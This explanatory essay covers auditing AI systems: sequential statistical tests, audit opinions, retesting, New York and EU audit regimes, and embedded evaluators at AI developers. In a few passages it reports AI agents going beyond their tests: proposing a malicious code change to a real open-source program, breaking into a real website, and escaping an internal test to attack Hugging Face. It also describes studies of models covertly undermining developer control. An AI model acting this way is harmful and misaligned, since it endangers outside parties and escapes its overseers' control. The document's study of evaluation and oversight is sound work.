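ISO advises auditors to report evidence of an "immediate and significant risk" without delay to the auditee and, as appropriate, to the client. This order makes sense when the auditee runs the dangerous process. Here the patients are in the care of the client, the hospital, so the auditor should call the hospital first and the supplier straight afterwards. ISO also advises the audit team to pass concerns outside the audit's scope to its leader, who may then tell the client and the auditee. An auditor hired to measure the miss rate should therefore still report a faulty screen.

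The hospital must then decide what to do about the trial. Switching the model off could harm patients if the staff have got out of the habit of sorting them without it. It might be safer that night to have a nurse check every patient for whom the model gives no output. The audit can continue, because it uses last winter's records and endangers nobody.

Testing an AI agent can itself do harm. In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program. The institute declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access.

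According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, the institute then examined 122 test runs and found 19 cases, spread over ten runs, in which an agent had taken action involving real people or organisations. Seventeen of the cases involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The maintainer of the program had rejected the malicious change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Stopping the tests alone would not have shown how often agents had acted this way or which models were involved. Auditors can continue an investigation without repeating the danger by reading the records of finished runs.

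The fault may also lie partly with the auditor. OpenAI describes a test by the outside evaluator Irregular in which the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The model broke into a real website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. Irregular paused the evaluations and began to repair the environment. In such a case, the audit can't resume until someone has shown that the environment is cut off from the internet, even if the model needs no repair.

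### When the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose the auditor tests the model on 59 urgent cases under the plan that allows no misses, and the model misses one. The model does not pass, but either a good or a bad model could plausibly miss one case.

The hospital may reasonably stop here and keep its current way of sorting patients. The supplier of a good model will want to continue, since a larger sample would probably settle the question. But an auditor who extends a test only when the model has not passed gives it extra chances to pass.

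Suppose the auditor checks the results after 59, 93 and 181 urgent cases, and passes the model as soon as it has no misses at the first check, at most one at the second or at most four at the third. Each check alone would pass a model with a true miss rate of 5% slightly less than 5% of the time, but together they pass it about 10% of the time. More checks raise the risk further. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who checks an ordinary test continually and without limit is certain to get a false positive eventually. In the hospital's case, a model exactly at the 5% limit would eventually pass.

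After a negative finding, the auditor can test again on a new, larger sample and include the first test in the number of attempts. It is better to choose a test from the start that allows repeated checks.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published such a test in 1945. The hospital first names two miss rates: 1%, at which a model ought to pass, and 5%, at which it ought to fail. It accepts a 5% risk of error in each case. The auditor then keeps a running ratio:

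ratio = probability of the results so far if the miss rate is 5% ÷ probability of the same results if it is 1%

The ratio starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, because a miss is five times as likely with the bad model. Each urgent patient the model flags multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The model fails when the ratio reaches 19 and passes when it falls to 1/19. The threshold is 19 because a bad model should fail 95% of the time and a good one may fail 5% of the time, and 95/5 is 19.

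If the model misses nobody, the ratio falls below 1/19 at the 72nd case and the model passes. If its third miss comes at the 48th case, the ratio is 5³ × (0.95/0.99)⁴⁵, or about 19.5, and the model fails. One case later, the third miss would bring the ratio only to about 18.8, and the test would go on. The table gives the first few limits:

| Misses so far | Fails if the latest miss comes no later than | Passes at |
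|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | case 72 |
| 1 | cannot fail yet | case 112 |
| 2 | case 8 | case 152 |
| 3 | case 48 | case 192 |
| 4 | case 88 | case 232 |

The test takes about 110 urgent cases on average if the true miss rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%. The fixed plan with similar risks needs 181 cases. For a good model, the test saves each doctor about 35 hours on average. The test takes longest for a model whose miss rate is between these two. At 2.5%, it takes about 160 cases on average, and the model passes only slightly more often than it fails.

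A single test can run much longer than the average, so the hospital should set a maximum in advance. If the test reaches that maximum without a decision, the auditor can report "inconclusive" without raising the risk of a false pass. The cases must also arrive in random order. If the doctors judged all the easy cases first, the model could pass before it was tested on a difficult one.

If the test stops early, the hospital learns less about everything else. A model that passes after 72 urgent cases has been tested on only about 14 patients aged 75 or over, far too few for a finding about that group. The hospital can run a separate sequential test for older patients, or use the fixed sample if it needs results for several groups.

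### Betting against the model

Wald's test requires the hospital to specify two miss rates. Newer methods need fewer assumptions and let the auditor stop for any reason, such as running out of budget, without raising the risk of a false alarm. Statisticians call these methods "anytime-valid".

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses a sequential test to check whether a model treats two groups equally. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets, before seeing each result, that the model is unfair. At the hospital, each bet could cover one younger and one older urgent patient. If the gambler stakes half her money on the model favouring younger patients, her money grows by half when the model flags the younger patient and misses the older one, shrinks by half when it does the opposite, and stays the same when it treats both alike.

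If the model is fair, no betting strategy can make money on average, and a bettor who starts with 1 dollar has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. An auditor who declares the model unfair when the bettor reaches 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however often anyone checks her balance. If she bets half her money each time, eight wins in a row are enough. In the actual method, a formula adjusts the direction and size of each bet based on earlier results.

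The researchers compared this betting method with ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test after each new batch of data, without any correction, sometimes detected an unfair model sooner but produced a very high rate of false alarms. When the researchers halved the permitted risk of a false alarm at each repetition, the test controlled false alarms as long as the data did not change over time, but it usually took longer than betting to detect unfairness.

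The method also works when the model or the population changes, so betting can be used to monitor a model after the hospital has switched it on. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the bets still detected the change. But if the gambler never gets rich, the auditor has not shown that the model is fair.

Zhou and colleagues extend betting to audits in which the auditor chooses which cases to sample next. After noticing that the model misses patients who need interpreters, the auditor can sample more of these patients and bet that the model will miss them too. The model fails the audit if the bets make enough money, because that would be very unlikely if every sufficiently large group met the required standard. The auditor has to set the minimum group size, which was 5% of cases in the paper's experiments. That minimum would have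 excluded the hospital's interpreter patients, who made up only 3% of the urgent sample.

To pass a model, the auditor first sets a budget of cases for finding a fault, and starts to collect evidence that the search has failed only after using up that budget. The paper proves that no valid test can usefully collect this evidence sooner. An audit can therefore fail a model before the budget is used up, but not pass one. If there is too little evidence for either result, the audit is inconclusive.

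The researchers tried this on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on those where the model was least accurate. Across the experiments, adaptive audits sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

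In a separate simulation, auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed models with a real fault, because they rarely sampled the cases it affected. The hospital could easily mistake such a pass for proof that the model works for everyone. The method makes an open search statistically valid, but it doesn't make a weak auditor better at finding faults.

Clients with several sites can also pool their test results. According to *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026), merging functions can combine separate sequential tests into another valid one. For example, five hospitals that use the same model could each run a test and merge the results.

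### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed opinions

Once the work stops, the auditor has to turn a mixture of failed criteria and missing evidence into a conclusion. Financial auditors have fixed terms for this. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* distinguishes a fault that the auditor has found from evidence that the auditor could not get, and then considers how far the effects reach. An effect is "pervasive" if it is not confined to specific parts of the accounts, if it affects a substantial proportion of them, or if it concerns something fundamental to readers' understanding. Applied to the hospital's audit, the opinions could look like this:

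| | Serious but limited effect | Serious and pervasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a fault | Qualified opinion: Version 3 meets the criteria, except that two releases are missing from the log | Adverse opinion: Version 3 misses about 8% of urgent adults and does not meet the hospital's requirements |
| The auditor lacked evidence | Qualified opinion: Version 3 meets the criteria, except for the possible effects of one month's releases, which the auditor could not inspect | Disclaimer of opinion: the reference labels are unusable, so the auditor gives no opinion on Version 3 |

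The difference between the two rows matters most when a sample is inconclusive. One miss in 59 cases is too little evidence for an adverse opinion, so the auditor should disclaim an opinion on the miss rate and say how many more cases would probably settle it.

Under the standard, an auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole also may not add a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. By analogy, the hospital's auditor could still list the positive finding on the number of flags, but should not issue a separate clean opinion on it for the supplier to put in a brochure. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion must still describe any other known faults that would have changed the opinion by themselves, though this rule does not require a search for more.

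If the auditee causes the lack of evidence, the auditor follows a sequence of steps in the standard. Suppose the supplier closes its code repository in week 4. The auditor first asks it to restore access. If it refuses, the auditor informs those who oversee the supplier's management and looks for another way to get the evidence, perhaps from the release files the hospital has received. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws if the law and circumstances permit, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. Before withdrawing, the auditor must report any faults already found that would have changed the opinion. An auditor who has nearly finished may instead complete as much as possible, disclaim an opinion and explain why.

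*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), issued by Ireland's audit supervisor, IAASA, keeps all three terms for financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Model auditors would do well to adopt them, because a buyer can't tell from "fail" alone whether the model is bad or the evidence is missing. The auditors would have to decide for themselves what counts as pervasive. For example, a 50% miss rate among patients who need an interpreter affects few patients, but it may be fundamental to a hospital in a city with many recent immigrants.

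### Repair and retesting

ISO lets the auditee decide how to correct a fault, and the correction is usually due by an agreed date. Verifying the correction may take an hour if the fault was a missing log entry, but a model that missed too many patients has to be tested again.

The new test needs fresh cases. If the supplier received the records of the missed patients to find out what went wrong, those records could leak into training, so rerunning the old cases would show only whether the supplier had fixed the known errors. To reduce the number of new cases that need labels, the auditor can give the supplier half of the missed records and keep the rest secret, or describe the pattern of errors without sharing any records. Even a secret sample gradually becomes less useful as it is reused, because the supplier learns a little from each result about which changes help.

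The auditor must also decide how much of the audit to repeat. If the supplier corrects only its log, the model's files stay the same and the earlier miss rate is still valid. But if the supplier lowers the score above which the model flags a patient, the miss rate might fall from 8% to 3% while the share of patients flagged rises from 21.5% to 29%, above the limit of 25%. An auditor who repeated only the failed test would wrongly pass the model. Retraining can change the output for any patient, so it requires a full rerun, including the results for each group. A partial rerun is enough only if the supplier can show that the change could not have affected the other results.

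Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass even if every sample is new. If a supplier submits the same model, with a true miss rate of 5%, to the 59-case plan five times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 22%. After 14 attempts, the chance is about 50%.

The simplest safeguard is to refuse a retest when the files and settings have not changed. If the client wants more evidence about the same version, the auditor should combine all the results. Suppose the model misses three of 59 cases at the first attempt and none of 59 at the second. The second result alone would be a pass, but the combined result is three misses in 118. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would miss three or fewer about 15% of the time, so the evidence is still too weak for a pass.

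A supplier can get around this rule by making a trivial change each time. The hospital can respond by halving the permitted risk of a false pass at every attempt, as Chugg and colleagues did in one of their comparisons. If it allows 2.5% at the first attempt, 1.25% at the second and so on, the total risk stays below 5% however often the supplier returns. Under a plan that allows no misses, the first attempt then needs 72 urgent cases, the second 86 and the fifth 126. Even a repaired model with a true miss rate of 1% would pass the fifth attempt only 28% of the time. By then the auditor should use a larger sample that allows some misses, and the supplier could fairly be asked to pay for the extra labels.

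These safeguards work only if the auditor knows about every attempt. The report should list every version tested, including those that failed, with the date, what the supplier changed, the sample and the result. The hospital should also require the supplier to disclose audits by other firms, because four failures elsewhere would make a single pass much less convincing. This record is harder to keep for programs that modify themselves, since each round produces a new version. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (2026) deals with anytime-valid verdicts for such programs.

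### Choosing between stopping and continuing

The hospital and its auditor can agree on a table like this one before the audit begins:

| Situation | Stop | Continue | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model version, test cases or labels are wrong | Work that depends on the faulty input | Work that doesn't depend on it | "Not determined" for the affected criteria, with the reason |
| The supplier withholds evidence | The whole audit, if no other evidence will do and the gap is pervasive | The search for other evidence | A qualified opinion or a disclaimer, and all faults found so far |
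| The model breaks a "never" or "every" criterion | Further attempts to prove the same failure | The other criteria, and the search for the cause | A negative finding, with the counterexample |
| The model exceeds the limit on misses, and the hospital has other suppliers | Labelling, once the planned rule has decided the result | Cheap checks, such as reading the missed records | A negative finding, with the stopping rule |
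| The model exceeds the limit on misses, and the hospital wants it repaired | Nothing, unless labels are very expensive | The full sample and the search for causes | A negative finding, with every known fault |
| Somebody is in immediate danger | Whatever is causing the danger | Study of existing records | The danger, at once, to whoever can remove it |
| The evidence is inconclusive | The test, if the planned maximum is reached | A sequential test, or a new and larger sample | "Inconclusive", with the number of cases and misses |
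| The supplier returns with a repaired model | Reliance on old results that the change may affect | Fresh cases, and a full rerun unless the change is clearly isolated | Every attempt, including the failures |

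## Whether audit reports lead to correction

The hospital can insist on a correction because it hasn't paid yet. If Version 3 misses too many urgent patients, the supplier has to fix it or lose the sale. Job applicants and social media users don't buy the models that sort them or determine what they see, so they can't withhold payment. For them, a bad audit result leads to a correction only if a regulator, public pressure or the auditee's own managers bring one about.

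### New York City's bias audits

The *Framework* paper's 14 criteria are for Local Law 144, a law on automated hiring tools that New York City has enforced since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

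For a tool that selects candidates, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate the same impact ratio as in the paper's criteria. If the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women, the selection rates are 30% and 24%, and the women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. The auditor repeats this for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, but may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

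For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The women's impact ratio, which is their rate divided by the men's, is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 75 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

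The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has met the audit requirement and may keep using the tool, unless doing so breaks another law against discrimination. Any correction therefore has to come from publicity, which depends on employers posting their results.

Few audit reports lead to correction. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools, which would be a correction,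 or may have kept the results to themselves, and the study can't show which.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's hotline, 75% did not reach the right department. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a rejection anyway, since most never learn how a tool scored them.

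The fixed criteria did let students count the reports, and they let the comptroller repeat the department's work and show how much it had missed. But neither review establishes that an audit led an employer to repair a biased tool.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that run online platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to respond to an unfavorable audit. These companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Among other things, the auditor examines how they assess and reduce the risks of their recommender systems, the models that choose what each user sees.

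The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the European Commission's rules for these audits, a negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that published one report late could therefore get the same overall opinion as one that never assessed the risks to children, so readers have to look at the conclusions on each obligation.

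If the auditor could not examine something or reach an opinion on it, the report must explain why. This requirement resembles the disclaimer of opinion in financial auditing and prevents an auditor from treating missing evidence as a pass without disclosing it.

An auditor who gives any opinion other than "positive" must include recommendations and a timetable. The company has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. The Commission can still fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the underlying obligations.

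Companies published the first audit reports in late 2024. Some auditors gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about the most disputed matters. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened that case two years earlier, before the first audits were due, so the audits did not prompt it. The implementation reports are better evidence of whether audits lead to correction, but they contain the companies' own account of what they plan to do. The next year's auditor still has to check that they did it.

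### Responses by AI developers

Most outside evaluations of leading AI models create no duty to respond at all. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines what the developers did anyway. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They found 1,120 separate findings in them and narrowed these down in two steps:

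| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

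A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments did not make up for the companies' lack of response. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action in only one case.

The 86% of findings without a documented response may include some that companies fixed quietly. A company may repair a fault without crediting the people who found it, and it has some reason to keep quiet about a safeguard that attackers would like to understand. If companies had quietly dealt with half of these 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. A documented response also doesn't prove that the repair worked. The study is strong evidence that the public usually can't tell whether a company has corrected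 a fault, and weaker evidence that companies rarely correct them. The Belfer Center also compares evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

### Fixed criteria or open investigation

None of these studies compares fixed criteria with open investigation on the same models, so there is only indirect evidence about which leads to more correction. Local Law 144's audit criteria are about as rigid as possible, but there is little sign that the law has changed hiring tools. The best example of a correction in this field came from an open investigation that no law required, Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a health algorithm. The manufacturer worked with them to correct the algorithm's target.

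One success can't show that open investigation is generally better, especially since researchers are more likely to write about a correction than about a letter nobody answered. But the case suggests that an open investigation helps the auditee more when it ends with a specific measurement than when it ends with a general worry. The researchers turned their discovery into a number that the manufacturer could recalculate on its own data, so the manufacturer could confirm the fault, try a repair and see how much the number fell.

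The supplier's duty to respond to an audit probably matters more than the audit's method. A precise criterion would do little for patients if the hospital's contract said only that the supplier must publish its miss rate. If the contract instead required a written answer to every finding within a month, the hospital could press the supplier on the trouble with interpreters as well as on the miss rate. In either case, someone has to retest the repaired model on new cases before calling the fault corrected.

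### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, leading AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) defines an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. The paper argues that testing a model through external interfaces before its release reveals little about risks that arise inside the company. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which METR investigated in August, because the agents escaped from an internal test.

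Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, the research organisations Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

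A group of evaluators and researchers had already proposed terms for such work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions: independence, a range of evaluators and viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. The table compares three of the arrangements with the letter:

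| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | The Forum's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like use of internal tools and systems | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | The same as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments |
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Models, serious incidents and the company's practices |
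| Redaction | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | Only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, within a time limit |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with restrictions on what employees said | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Findings and evidence |

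Anthropic's terms come closest to the Forum's. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The employees can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, confirms that Anthropic can't block their conclusions.

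OpenAI's terms are narrower, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The pilot lasts six weeks, and the two organisations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

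Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning.

Information from conversations with employees is harder for Apollo to use. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule could prevent Apollo from repeating an employee's mistake, but readers may never learn of an engineer's warning about a poorly documented problem.

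NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

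According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot by early December, and researchers at Nightingale warn that the restrictions may prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If they do, the right conclusion would be "not determined", and OpenAI shouldn't present the absence of a negative finding as a pass.

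The other two assessments differ in purpose. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can choose its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's assessment may well bring the quickest corrections of the four, because the people who receive the findings can change the model, but outsiders will find it harder to hold OpenAI to them.

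### What redaction does to a conclusion

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much information readers can lose through redaction. In it, METR assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the report for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

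METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

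Readers can follow this part of the argument and disagree with it, but they can't evaluate most of the rest because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, but it applies most strongly to evidence about what makes AI research faster, which was the subject of the assessment.

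On Mowshowitz's reading in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A reader who expects a shortage of computing power to slow AI R&D therefore can't check whether METR considered this properly. Readers can give METR's conclusion some weight because METR is careful, but they can't test the reasoning behind it.

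METR reduces the damage from redaction by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. From the list, readers can tell roughly what evidence is missing, but not whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so redaction prevents a second opinion where one would be most valuable.

Redaction terms also varied. According to news reports, the October arrangement allowed certain sensitive findings to be redacted, whereas METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment. A reader therefore has to check each report's terms rather than rely on the general announcement.

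The Digital Services Act offers a better model. A platform may remove confidential information from the published version of its audit, but it must send regulators the complete version with its reasons for the removals. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than having no other reader, but the committee is part of the foundation, not a public authority.

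Despite the redactions, the public learned something through METR's access that it could not have learned otherwise. Anthropic published a risk report in August and shared a private version with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it seemed plausible the company exceeded two overall. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one indicator.

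METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic didn't concede in the filing that the August report was wrong.

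### Payment and independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. The AI Evaluator Forum would let a company pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, but wouldn't let the company own the evaluator or do other significant business with it. Several signatories work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, including METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in the terms as well as experience of them.

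An evaluator that refuses payment can still lack independence in other ways. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers "No". METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

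The last objection matters most for correction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But an AI company, unlike a bank, can respond to a critical report by declining to renew the arrangement, which is voluntary. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but a letter can't compel a company to let the evaluators back in.

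Funding also affects which evaluations take place. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about their models. Developers carried out 68% of these evaluations themselves. A small group of outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers they helped evaluate. The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be other ties. Philanthropic funding raises questions too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good.

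*why ai evaluation regimes are bad* raises the more basic objection that evaluators let companies continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. This is an objection to the rules about who must act on a result. The hospital puts the burden of proof on its supplier by refusing to switch on Version 3 until the model passes, and it would use the same tests under the opposite rule.

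The companies' reasons justify some limits better than others. Anthropic says some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to keep a document from the public, but weaker reasons to keep it from an evaluator who works on the company's own equipment under a confidentiality agreement. They also don't explain why Transluce can't publish even general conclusions about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Readers have reason to want such conclusions, because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

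### State laws

US states have begun to replace voluntary access with legal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess them, but it doesn't require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

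Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent third-party audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. The coalition, which advised lawmakers on the bill, doesn't mention any duty to carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain a refusal. If the law has no such duty, a developer could publish a negative finding and change nothing, as an employer can under New York City's Local Law 144.

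California and Virginia are starting by working on rules for auditors. California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for organisations that verify AI developers' compliance. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.
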